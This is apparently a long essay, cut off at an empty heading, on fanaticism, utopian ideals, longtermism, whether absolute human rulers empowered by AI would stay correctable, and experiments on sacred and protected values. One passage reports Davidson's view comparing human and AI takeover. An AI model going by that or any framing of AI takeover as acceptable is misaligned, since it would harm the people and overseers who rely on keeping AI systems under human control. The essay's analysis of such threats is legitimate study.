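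Berlin lets governments weigh liberty against equality, security and other values, but only above a minimum that they may not touch. That minimum is a sacred value in Tetlock's sense, so refusing to make trade-offs can protect people from coercion as well as lead to it. A sacred right forbids certain acts, whereas a sacred goal can require any act that promotes it. A ruler's subjects are safer if he is closed-minded about torture and would never consider it.

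Doubt about whether the means will work challenges the third premise by raising *q* or lowering *p*. Tarnmoor's *Beware of the Passionate Idealist* (2014) quotes a late message in which Berlin describes idealists who keep breaking eggs with no omelette in sight, until they forget the omelette. The deaths are certain and come first, while the benefits are only a forecast. This is a good reason to be suspicious, but it cannot replace a right, because someone can always claim to have found a kind of coercion that works.

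Popper also objects that nobody may treat the misery of one generation as a mere means to the happiness of later ones, however many people would benefit, because otherwise each generation could be sacrificed for the next. A utopian will answer that the sacrifices stop when the perfect society arrives. To rebut this, Popper needs something like Berlin's claim that it never will. His rule is also less clear about imposing hardship to prevent much greater misery later, which is what many revolutionaries would have said they were doing.

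The value of keeping options open bears on the second premise. Suppose a ruler is 60% confident in his ideal and could impose it permanently today, for an expected value of 0.6*V*. If he waits, people have a 90% chance of finding the right ideal, unless the opportunity disappears first, which has probability *x*. Waiting is then worth 0.9(1 − *x*)*V*, which is better as long as *x* is below one third. The ruler has an obvious reply, that enemies are about to attack and there will be no second chance, so claims of urgency deserve as much suspicion as claims of certainty.

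### Utopians who did not kill, and killers without a utopia

Many utopians have harmed nobody. The Shakers, a Protestant sect in nineteenth-century America, owned property in common, gave up sex and refused to fight. Robert Owen, a Welsh mill owner, founded the cooperative village of New Harmony in Indiana in the 1820s. It broke down within a few years, and many of its members simply left. *Berlin*, a Los Angeles Times article on the philosopher, remarks that far more utopians fail unnoticed than succeed in changing the world.

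Owen and the Shakers accepted the first two premises as firmly as any revolutionary. But Owen expected a good example to win people over, so he saw little use for coercion, and the Shakers thought violence was wrong. Neither had an army, so they are weak evidence about what utopians do with power. The Anabaptists, a radical Protestant movement, are a better test. In 1534 some of them took over the German city of Münster, abolished private property, drove out residents who refused baptism and executed dissenters. After the city fell, Menno Simons led other Anabaptists who renounced violence, and their Mennonite descendants still do. People from the same movement with similar hopes for God's kingdom behaved very differently, depending on what they thought they were permitted to do to bring it about.

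Perpetrators have also killed on a huge scale without aiming for a perfect society. Leopold II's agents in the Congo wanted rubber and ivory. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and allied militias killed hundreds of thousands of suspected communists, mainly to destroy a movement they feared. Leader Maynard argues that perpetrators usually present mass killing as a matter of security. The argument also fits killing for security, because *V* can stand for a disaster averted. Its force comes from the size of the stakes, which can seem as great to people who fear an enemy as to people who hope for a utopia.

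Following Popper's advice to fight concrete evils does not always prevent coercion either. During India's state of emergency in the 1970s, officials sterilized millions of people, many of them under pressure or threat, in a campaign against overpopulation and poverty.

Berlin knew that people had slaughtered each other for millennia, but in a passage that Schneiderman (2014) quotes, he says that the crimes of Attila, Genghis Khan and Napoleon "pale into insignificance" beside those of Lenin, Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot. The later rulers also had larger populations to kill and modern states to do it with, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their ideals. Berlin also offers little evidence that tyrants believed a perfect society justified unlimited coercion. He writes that he has "no doubt" of it, but an opportunist who killed for other reasons could have given the same speeches.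 The Khmer Rouge seem a much clearer case of this reasoning.

### In defence of utopian thought

In *Picture Imperfect* (2005), the American historian Russell Jacoby argues that Berlin and Popper blamed utopians for violence that came mostly from nationalism, ethnic hatred and religious conflict. He denies that Nazism was utopian in any useful sense. He also distinguishes blueprint utopians, who plan the future down to the dining arrangements, from "iconoclastic" utopians, who long for a better world but refuse to describe it. The iconoclasts do not claim to know what the final society would look like, so they reject the second premise. Jacoby argues that without this longing for a better world, politics is reduced to minor adjustments.

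He is right that Berlin and Popper group very different movements together. But refusing to describe the perfect society in detail may not make people safer. *The Politics of Democracy* notes that Marx professed to dislike utopianism and left the concrete forms of the new society to history. Lenin and Stalin still ruled in Marx's name, and the lack of a description made it harder to show that they had failed to build what he promised.

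The sociologist Erik Olin Wright keeps the utopian ambition but tests the proposals. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), he asks whether a proposed institution is desirable, whether it would work as intended, and whether people could achieve it from present conditions. His examples include Wikipedia, worker cooperatives and the participatory budget of Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents helped decide how the city spent its money. All of these existed, so people could study their failures. Wright was also sceptical of sudden revolutionary breaks. His method is close to Popper's piecemeal engineering, but with a longer-term goal.

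Popper admits that people have achieved many ideals that others had dogmatically declared impossible. John Rawls, a liberal philosopher, used the phrase "realistic utopia" for his theory of international justice. E-International Relations quotes him as saying that such political philosophy extends what people ordinarily think is politically possible. None of these three writers needs the fourth premise, so a person can hope for a radically better society and still refuse to kill for it.

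### The charge against longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it. In *The Hinge of History* (also published by Common Dreams, 2021), Singer (2021) worries that focusing on extinction can make today's problems seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that makes human survival more likely. He notes that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. He does not suggest that any present longtermist would accept atrocities, but he points out that Marx did not foresee terror in his name either.

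The numbers in this literature are large enough to make the worry reasonable. Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. Here the reduction in risk, *p*, is 10⁻⁸ and its value in lives, *pV*, is at least 10⁸, so *V* is at least 10¹⁶. On these figures, if killing a hundred million people reduced the risk by that amount, the expected benefit would at least equal the lives lost. Bostrom was arguing for prevention and wrote that there are other moral ends besides avoiding existential catastrophe, but the arithmetic does not distinguish between funding research and carrying out a purge.

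Singer's remedy is to prefer measures that also help people now. The Prindle Institute (2022) similarly answers the charge of fanaticism by arguing that better values and more just societies today may be the best preparation for future crises. But work aimed directly at preventing pandemics probably reduces the risk of extinction more than general education does. And even if humane measures help the future, that does not rule out using cruel measures too.

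Some longtermists also doubt the claim of urgency. William MacAskill argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that the present is very unlikely to be the most important time in history, and that people's ability to influence events has been growing and will probably keep growing. If he is right, there is less reason to take drastic steps now and more reason to leave decisions to better-informed successors.

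The more direct reply appeals to *side constraints*, which are limits on what we may do to people, however much good would result. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argue that people should do roughly what is best for the far future when the stakes are very high, but one of their conditions is that doing so violates no serious side constraints. A donor choosing between charities meets this condition, but a would-be dictator does not. This answers Singer if the constraints are absolute. However, many philosophers who believe in constraints allow exceptions to prevent a large enough catastrophe, and few catastrophes would be larger than human extinction.

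Moral uncertainty might help where constraints are in doubt. Suppose a woman gives 90% credence to a theory that forbids killing innocent people and 10% to maximising expected value. If she weights each theory's verdict by her credence in it, she will not kill. If she instead multiplies the value each theory assigns to the killing by her credence, she may. Take *V* = 10¹⁶, *C* = 10⁸ and a *p* of one in a million. On the maximising theory, killing has a net expected gain of 9.9 billion lives, or 990 million after multiplying by 10%. To outweigh this, the other theory would have to count the killing as worse than the loss of 1.1 billion lives. A theory that she thinks is probably false could therefore decide the matter, which decision theorists call fanaticism. Uncertainty about morality protects potential victims only if she limits how far one theory's enormous numbers can override the rest.

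## The case that rulers stay correctable, or that fanatics are not the main danger

Althaus and colleagues, Berlin and Popper all trace the danger to what rulers believe. Some writers on AI find this too pessimistic, because they expect most rulers, even cruel ones, to behave better once nobody can threaten them. Others think anyone with overwhelming power is dangerous, whatever they believe. Others suspect that people mostly use "fanatic" for those whose convictions they find inconvenient.

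### Cruelty as a means

Dictators do many of their worst deeds to stay in power. They pay off cronies, jail rivals and rig elections, and a dictator who stopped might soon be overthrown. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, applies this to the Russian president in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's version of preference idealization. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. Putin has friends, and almost certainly people he loves. Habryka thinks that if Putin could learn anything he liked and no longer had to fight for his position, he would probably want a world full of flourishing people.

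Davidson (2025) also argues, in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, that a world leader might act more morally once his power is secure. People with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) often treat others badly because it gets them something, but a leader with very advanced technology and material abundance has less to gain by doing so.

No past ruler has been completely safe from overthrow. Many tyrants had reason to expect that they and their families would be killed if they lost power, and frightened people are often cruel. We may therefore learn little from history about how a ruler whom nobody can overthrow would behave. But this also leaves optimists with little evidence. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka, one commenter looked at hereditary rulers who had lived fairly free of pressure and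 judged that about half had ruled well. He thought the rest had fallen under the influence of self-interested nobles. Another commenter replied that people have obvious incentives to tell stories about a good king with wicked advisers, whether or not they are true. Hereditary rulers are also an imperfect comparison for usurpers, who have to want power badly enough to seize it.

Davidson takes this last problem seriously. He expects those who seize power to be worse than average, perhaps much worse, and notes that humans may hurt others out of sadism or revenge even when they gain nothing by it. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, so his note hardly supports trusting human rulers. The commenter who looked at hereditary rulers guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and that because they are over-represented among the powerful,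 the risk of getting such a ruler is about 10%. Even if that guess is right, a 10% risk of a permanent sadistic ruler is frightening.

Habryka accepts that a ruler might torture his enemies forever, but thinks this would rarely outweigh the good he did elsewhere. A ruler who hates Bob could torture him, but to ruin the whole future he would have to create and torture something like trillions of copies of Bob as well. Habryka thinks this probably takes a fanatical dedication that is incompatible with holding power, since people with very broken minds can't hold highly competitive positions. This is the weakest step in the essay, because Hitler, Stalin and Mao, all of whom Althaus and colleagues regard as fanatics, won fierce struggles for power.

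### Advice the ruler has to want

Rulers also do harm because they are badly informed. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple its meat production in a year. He met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which crippled later production, and he killed himself in 1960. An honest AI adviser with no career to protect could have warned Khrushchev that the promise was absurd.

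But correcting a ruler's mistakes doesn't necessarily improve his aims. A torturer who takes advice on avoiding mistakes just becomes better at torture. Davidson says only that a human who followed AI advice could avoid blunders, such as mishandling threats, as well as an AI could.

*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) examines the more ambitious hope that advice would improve a ruler's values too. It reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the paper believed even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future, because he would work out what is valuable and come to want it. This view has some merit, since many moral disagreements rest on factual errors, or on mistakes in reasoning that people recognise once someone points them out. With advanced AI, a ruler could also run billions of simulations of himself reflecting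 for millions of years.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the ruler may not care about the result of such reflection. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would see no sense in such reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their more reflective selves alien. Hearing the arguments might not help much either, if they are as remote from the ruler's concerns as online privacy would be from a Sumerian priest's. In their summary of this work, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, they add that people might deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity, ideology or self-interest.

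The commenter who guessed at the share of sadists thought it would be very weird for a ruler to go further and prevent himself from ever changing, and that few people would do it. Another replied that religious people might do it to make sure they never lose their faith. He would want a milder safeguard for himself, which his future self could remove only after persuading his present self. This sounds prudent for a decent person, but a fanatic could use the same device to keep a heretical future self from gaining control. A comment on *Alignment to evil* adds that a dictator's moral circle might shrink instead of growing, as he became more callous towards the people he played with.

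One of Habryka's commenters suggested that learning no god exists may not change the views of a believer who has just acquired godlike powers. If he thinks a god has the right to send people to hell, and he is now in effect a god, he can keep that belief and apply it to himself.

Habryka and his critics also apply different standards. Habryka mostly compares Putin's idealized values with a universe that is empty or shaped by inhuman values. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would achieve most of the value the future could hold, which they regard as a narrow target. A ruler who gave up persecution and then filled the galaxies with pleasant but mediocre suburbs would do well by Habryka's standard but fail theirs. So even if rulers wouldn't reach a near-best future, they might still abandon their worst aims.

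### Whether abundance makes people generous

The optimists have another argument, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think has some force. Selfish wants usually run into diminishing returns, but the wish to help others need not, because the millionth person saved from misery matters as much as the first. Suppose a ruler with wealth *W* spends *c* on himself and the rest on others, and his utility is

ln *c* + *k*(*W* − *c*),

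where *k* is the small weight he gives to other people. He does best when 1/*c* = *k*, so he keeps *c* = 1/*k*. If *k* is one in a million and he has a trillion dollars, he keeps one million and gives away 99.9999% of his wealth.

This depends on the logarithm. A ruler may want ever more years of bliss, or ever more shrines to himself, without tiring of them. If his selfish term is *sc* instead of ln *c*, he gives nothing whenever *s* is larger than *k*. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this weak evidence, and billionaires still have rivals to outdo, but it does not suggest that people become altruistic once they have enough. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note doubts that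 anyone ever has enough, because people count more things as basic needs as they get richer, as happened with air conditioning.

The argument works against the optimists when the ruler is a fanatic, because a desire to convert or punish the whole world doesn't run out either. Once he had all the palaces he wanted, he would spend nearly everything else on his ideology.

### Power as the danger

If rulers were often cruel because it was useful, they may have been kind for the same reason. The same critic argues that Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed their cooperation. If AI could have replaced them, he might have had no reason to spare them or most other people.

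King Leopold II is a good example of how much power matters. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with a parliament. In the Congo Free State, which he controlled personally, his agents used murder and mutilation to extract rubber. His personality and beliefs were the same in both places, but he had far more power over the people in the Congo. His rule there ended in 1908, after an international campaign, when Belgium overruled him and took the territory.

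One reader of the post by Althaus and colleagues made this objection by pointing to the Mongols. Removing fanaticism from the world, he wrote, would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan, who didn't need to think his enemies evil to conquer them. In his view, the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism happened because one side was far stronger, and such powers would often have harmed as many people without an ideology. He made an exception for atrocities such as Stalin's Great Purge, which were useless even to the people who carried them out.

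The authors replied that, by their tally of atrocities, the wand would still be worth having. They noted that Genghis Khan may have believed heaven had destined him to rule, although the critic considered this weak evidence because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. More importantly, they said, a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, and he should in principle be open to reflection, compromise and moral trade. This is a good answer if the question is which ruler could produce the very worst future, but it offers less reassurance to people who stand in the conqueror's way.

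They also argued, against the objection, that costly wars are less likely when one side is much stronger than when rivals are evenly matched, and that the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was overwhelmingly strong, were unusually peaceful. But that imbalance was between states, and American presidents still faced elections, courts and a free press at home. An AI-enabled seizure of power would remove those checks. The period also included the Rwandan genocide, in which a government and its militias killed hundreds of thousands of people who had little means of resisting.

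The critic also made an argument that the example of American dominance does not rebut. Even a benevolent ruler may change for the worse, and other people can correct him only if they have some power over him. On this view, ensuring that a ruler stays good and keeping power spread out are the same task. The argument holds even if fanatics are the worst rulers, because it is about good rulers who turn bad.

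Spreading power safely is difficult because if everyone had an AI that could design new weapons, violent fanatics would have one too. People who favour spreading power reply that defences would improve too. For example, somebody else's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement. Nobody knows whether defences would keep up with every kind of attack.

### "Fanatic" as a label

The philosopher Alberto Toscano published a critical history of the idea of fanaticism in 2010, which he discusses in an interview (Toscano and Selnes, 2015). The word comes from *fanum*, Latin for temple, and Romans used it for the seemingly wild cults of immigrants from the Near East, so from the start it described other people's religion. Voltaire set tolerance against fanaticism, yet praised Catherine the Great for sending troops to Poland to preach tolerance with bayonets. After the French Revolution, critics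 applied the idea to people they thought reasoned too much, such as revolutionaries who wanted to rebuild society on an abstract principle of equality. British officials in the nineteenth century used it for colonial revolts in places such as Sudan and Waziristan.

Toscano finds a common element in the political theorist Joel Olson's definition of fanaticism as "the extraordinary political mobilization of a refusal to compromise." This covers the radical abolitionists and the anti-fascist resistance as well as the far right. Toscano thinks refusing to compromise was sometimes a moral duty, though he grants that people can also refuse for repugnant reasons. His history matters here because a government that calls its opponents fanatics usually stops talking to them, and so never finds out whether they would have listened.

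The main reply is that conviction and fanaticism differ, as Althaus and colleagues say of Martin Luther King. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, for example, demanded an immediate end to slavery and publicly burned a copy of the US Constitution, which he considered pro-slavery. He also rejected violence for most of his career and relied on persuasion. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, at first shared Garrison's view of the Constitution. In 1851, after studying other abolitionists' arguments, he announced that he now read it as anti-slavery. He revised an important doctrine without becoming more willing to tolerate slavery. Both men fit Olson's definition, but neither combined dogmatic certainty, hatred and readiness to use any means.

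This answers the charge that the concept is empty, but not the worry about who applies it. Southern politicians routinely called abolitionists fanatics and would have been sure that Garrison met any test for fanaticism. It seems safer to judge people by which reasons they have responded to in the past than by how extreme they sound.

Toscano also doubts that fanatics are as single-minded as others imagine. Young people who went to fight in Syria often posted beheading videos alongside posts about their breakfasts and their love of cats. If fanatics are this inconsistent, their minds may be easier to change than their slogans suggest, although someone who is inconsistent about almost everything can still refuse to move on one point.

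### The facts in dispute

These views, and the view that fanatics in power never correct themselves, differ partly because they make different guesses about how people and regimes behave:

- Do sacred values ever yield to an offer or a new description? If they do, others could bargain with a fanatical ruler, at least while he still needs something from them.
- Does refutation work? Habryka expects people who know the truth to drop false beliefs that matter, while Althaus and colleagues expect fanatics to explain the evidence away.
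- Do people leave extremist movements, and do those who leave give up the beliefs as well?
- Can argument change an entrenched belief, especially when it comes from a patient and well-informed AI?
- Do doctrines and regimes moderate while the same people remain in charge? If they do so only after someone has replaced the leaders, a ruler whom nobody can replace is dangerous even if his movement would eventually have softened.
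- Do committed believers or opportunists win absolute power? The more often opportunists win, the less the stubbornness of fanatics matters, and the more depends on what unchecked power does to everyone else.

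## Whether sacred values can be traded or reframed

A fanatical ruler who still needs something from other people might accept a deal, but only if he is willing to give up some of what he holds sacred. Psychologists have studied people's refusal to make such trades since the 1990s. They first asked students about hypothetical choices, and later put similar questions to Israelis and Palestinians who faced such choices in real life.

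### Why people refuse

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) use the title term for much the same thing as sacred values. They think these values come more from rules about what people may do than from concern about the consequences. If so, people with a protected value should care little about quantity, so that cutting down a small forest seems as wrong as cutting down a large one. They should also care a lot about whether they take part themselves. For example, someone who wants to protect forests may think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase doesn't affect any forest. Baron and Spranca also expect people to get angry at the thought of trading off a protected value and to persuade themselves that no such trade is ever necessary.

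As Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues point out, people with a sacred value act as if it had infinite utility, and it isn't clear that this idea is coherent. A person who valued one forest infinitely would have to spend everything on protecting it and have nothing left for a second forest or for food.

The indifference to quantity may also depend on how researchers measure preferences. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* used two methods. One reproduced the earlier result, but the findings as a whole cast doubt on some of the properties that Baron and Spranca describe.

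Fiske and Tetlock explain people's refusal to trade sacred values by the kinds of relationships they have. They distinguish four: sharing within a community, ranking by authority, equal exchange, and market pricing. A trade becomes taboo when someone applies the rules of one relationship to something that belongs to another. On this account, buying a vote is taboo because it applies market pricing to something that belongs to equal exchange, in which everyone gets one vote. People object most when prices enter a communal relationship, such as the one between parents and children. They mind the reverse much less. For example, a shopkeeper who treats customers like family may seem nice.

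Officials with limited budgets have to make such trades anyway. Fiske and Tetlock list ways officials avoid blame, such as obscuring the trade, delaying it or passing it to someone else. Explaining the trade honestly is probably the least effective way. So a government may have put a price on something even if it says it never would.

### Outrage at the thought

Tetlock and colleagues tested how people react to forbidden thoughts in five experiments. In the first, they classified 90 of 127 students from campus political groups as libertarians, liberals, conservatives or Marxist socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house, and nine forbidden ones, including votes, body organs and adoption rights for orphans. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the forbidden purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. The libertarians, only 12 students, expressed little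 outrage at either.

The experiment also tested for *moral cleansing*, the reaffirming of one's values after contact with a forbidden thought. Students could offer to help fight a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to help if they had just read the list of forbidden purchases (about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 4.4 if they had not). Reading the list first made no difference to the Marxists, who were eager to help either way, or to the libertarians, who somewhat favored the proposal.

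The second experiment, with 228 participants, concerned a hospital administrator called Robert. In the taboo version, Robert could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend the $1,000,000 it would cost on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, only one liver was available and a six-year-old boy needed it just as badly. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, others that he found it very difficult and thought for a long time. He then saved Johnny or he didn't. Average outrage, again out of seven, was as follows:

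| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Long and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Thinking for a long time made Robert look better in the tragic version, whichever boy he saved, but worse in the taboo version, even when he ended up saving Johnny. Participants seem to have felt that a decent man would not need to think about the taboo choice. They were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign after reading the taboo version (4.88 against 4.06), and most willing when Robert had thought for a long time. This may be moral cleansing, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the story may simply have reminded people that hospitals need more organs.

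If followers judge their leaders as these participants judged Robert, a leader will lose standing when people see him weigh a sacred value against something ordinary, even if he ends up upholding the value. So he has a reason to reconsider only in private or not at all, and we can't infer much from his public certainty about how certain he is. A ruler who no longer needed followers would be free of this pressure, but that wouldn't make him want to reconsider.

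Robert's judges were observers, but Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, asked 84 students in Zurich to take the role of the person deciding. In one taboo scenario, the president of a flooded village had to choose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. Students found taboo choices unpleasant but easy, with an average difficulty of 2.34 out of seven, compared with 2.89 for a routine choice between job offers and 5.25 for tragic choices. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut that lets people decide without weighing the options. This is only modest support, since most people would find flood protection an easy choice anyway. If the suggestion is right, a ruler is more likely to think hard about a decision when he sees something sacred on both sides.

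### Facts that people refuse to use

The next two experiments by Tetlock and colleagues concerned statistics. In one, 199 students read about an insurance executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in towns with a high risk of fire and burglary. Some also read that 85% of those towns' residents were Black. Liberals who read this were the most likely to insist on the same price everywhere. They thought it would be wrong to use the statistics even if they were accurate, and they didn't dispute their accuracy any more than other students did.

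In the other, participants themselves set a price for a homeowner in a high-risk area, then learned that 70% of the area's population was Black. Afterward, 27 of 52 liberals lowered their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals who had unknowingly used the statistic also became more interested in attending a rally for racial equality.

This matters for any plan to correct a ruler by giving him better information. The liberals believed the relevant fact but held a moral principle against acting on it. Their principle was humane, and many people would call it correct. A ruler with a cruel principle could respond the same way, accepting every fact his adviser presented while denying that it had any bearing on what he should do.

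In the last experiment, 225 students considered "heretical counterfactuals" about how the life of Jesus might have gone differently. One was that if Joseph had not believed the angel's message about Mary's pregnancy, Jesus would have grown up without a father and developed a very different personality. Other students read similar claims about ordinary people, such as that adults whose fathers left early would have turned out differently if their fathers had stayed. Christian fundamentalists accepted this reasoning about ordinary people as readily as anyone else, but rejected it much more strongly than others did when it was applied to Jesus (7.4 on a nine-point scale, against 5.4 for the moderately religious). They were also angrier at an author who made such claims, and more likely to say that they would increase their support for religious causes in the coming year.

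Asking believers to imagine that events could have gone differently may strengthen their commitment, at least at first. The experiment measured intentions within a single session, so it doesn't show whether they changed if students kept thinking about Joseph afterward.

### Money and apologies

Critics of this research suspected that the values were only "pseudosacred" and that people would compromise for a large enough benefit. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) therefore surveyed people with much more at stake: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

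All the participants opposed the compromises. The researchers counted an issue as sacred for those who rejected any trade over it, no matter how much their people would benefit. By this test, 46% of the settlers held the land sacred, 54% of the students held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return sacred, and around 80% of the refugees held their right of return sacred.

Each participant then read a hypothetical peace deal. A third read the basic deal, a third read it with an added material benefit, and a third read it with a symbolic concession by the other side. There were two experiments in each population, and these are the offers in one of each:

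| Population | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claims to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
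| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The symbolic concessions were meant to add no material benefit to the deals. For example, the basic deal presented to the settlers already kept refugees out of Israel, so the Palestinians would be giving up only their claim to a right of return.

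A material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among settlers and students who did not hold the issue sacred, as an economist would expect, but increased both among those who did. This increase, called the backfire effect, also appeared among refugees who held the right of return sacred. Dislike of the payer is a poor explanation of the settlers' anger at money from the United States, though it might explain why Palestinian students resented Israeli money. Settlers with sacred values also became angrier in a further experiment, where the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of war or terrorism.

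Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among students with sacred values, they cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by 48%. If 40 out of 100 such students would otherwise have reacted that way, about 26 would after a concession. The odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters among settlers, and the odds of joy at a suicide attack fell by about half among refugees. Participants did not think the deals with concessions were more likely to succeed, so greater trust in the outcome doesn't seem to explain these reactions.

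Ginges and colleagues had good samples for such a difficult place, but the deals were hypothetical, so participants' answers had no consequences. They also used one-tailed tests for an effect only in the predicted direction, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. Even so, the overall fall in settlers' support for violence narrowly missed the usual threshold. The researchers reported reactions relative to the average, and people can still reject a deal that provokes less rage than another.

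Two interviews from June 2006 suggest that some leaders thought similarly. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologized for the Palestinian tragedy of 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state. Each wanted the other side to make its symbolic concession first, which makes such concessions hard to use. They may also have been bargaining, since neither gave anything up by asking.

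Even people with no money or army can offer a symbolic concession. A dictator's subjects could apologize to him or recognize his sacred claims. But he could also force them to say the words, which would then probably mean much less to him.

### Other conflicts and devoted actors

The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes the anthropologist Scott Atran, one of the researchers behind the peace-deal experiments, reporting similar results elsewhere. Material offers backfired over religious matters such as Islamic law and over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which originally had no religious meaning. This suggests that a government programme can become sacred within a few decades. If values can become sacred that quickly, they might also stop being sacred, though the Iranian result doesn't show this.

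Atran argues that sacred values signal who belongs to a group and work as moral commands, so people act on them whatever the likely outcome. In a summary published by the Library of Social Science (2018), he attributes part of a group's success to devoted actors, members whose commitment is far out of proportion to the results they could rationally expect. The summary draws on work with Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

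These surveys are weak evidence about devoted actors, however. A refugee who feels joy at a bombing has not agreed to carry one out, and usually only a small part of a population that shares a sacred cause ever commits violence for it. The surveys are even weaker evidence about rulers, because people willing to die for a cause do not necessarily end up leading it, and its leader may send others to die instead.

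### How protected values give way

The best evidence that these values are flexible comes from *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000). Baron and Leshner suspected that people who say "never, no matter how great the benefits" often haven't tried to think of great benefits. Someone might oppose cutting down any pristine rainforest without having considered that doing so could lead to a cure for cancer.

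In one study, researchers asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as building a dam that threatens many fish with extinction, and then asked them to think of exceptions to the ones they had ruled out. Students could think of an exception about half the time, but they changed their answers in only 10% of all the cases where they had first said "never".

A later experiment, with 63 participants, was more successful. After people tried to imagine benefits that would justify an action, the share of protected values among the challenged items fell from 48% to 34%. It stayed at about 46% among unchallenged items, so finding an exception to one absolute rule evidently did not lead people to look for exceptions to others. In 16 cases, people wrote down an exception but still said that no benefit could be great enough to justify the action.

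Most of the exceptions they thought of involved a benefit of the same kind as the harm, such as letting one species die out to save several others. People were also fairly relaxed about conflicts between two of their own protected values. In another experiment, participants imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes they had called protected. In 66% of cases they thought it would not be immoral to cut either. In 23% they said such choices could always be avoided, about twice as often as for ordinary values. This fits Baron and Spranca's prediction that people deny having to choose.

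Participants decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause deaths or extinctions, among other harms. Some said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm at all, and others said it was unacceptable even then. Yet these participants approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with 7.5% of the time when the chance was one in ten.

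This is inconsistent with placing an infinite value on avoiding the harm. Let *L* be how bad the harm is, *B* the benefit and *p* the chance of harm. Someone who weighs the expected harm against the benefit approves when *pL* < *B*. If *L* is infinite, so is *pL*, and no benefit is large enough. A person who approves at *p* = 10⁻⁷ and refuses at *p* = 10⁻¹ must therefore put a finite value on avoiding the harm, between 10*B* and 10,000,000*B*.

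Baron and Leshner also varied the number of times the harm would occur, from 1 to 125, to test whether people were just treating one in ten million as zero. People with protected values were less willing to accept the harm as the number rose, although the number would be irrelevant under a strict rule. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held."

Someone with an absolute rule could object that accepting a tiny risk does not break it. A man who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person can drive to work without contradicting himself, because his rule forbids killing, not every action that might lead to a death. Baron and Spranca's own theory allows this reply, because it treats protected values as rules about action. The results show that such people respond to the size of a risk, but not that they would sell a life for money.

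The participants were also mostly students, who earned a few dollars for answering questions about dolphins and rainforests, and few had built their lives around either. The West Bank surveys identified sacred values in much the same way, by asking whether people would refuse any trade whatever the benefit. But the researchers did not then ask settlers to think of exceptions, or whether they would accept a one-in-ten-million risk of losing the land. Some settlers might have been as flexible as the students, but I suspect fewer would have been, since a settler who thinks of an exception may have to explain it to his neighbours.

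### Redescribing the trade

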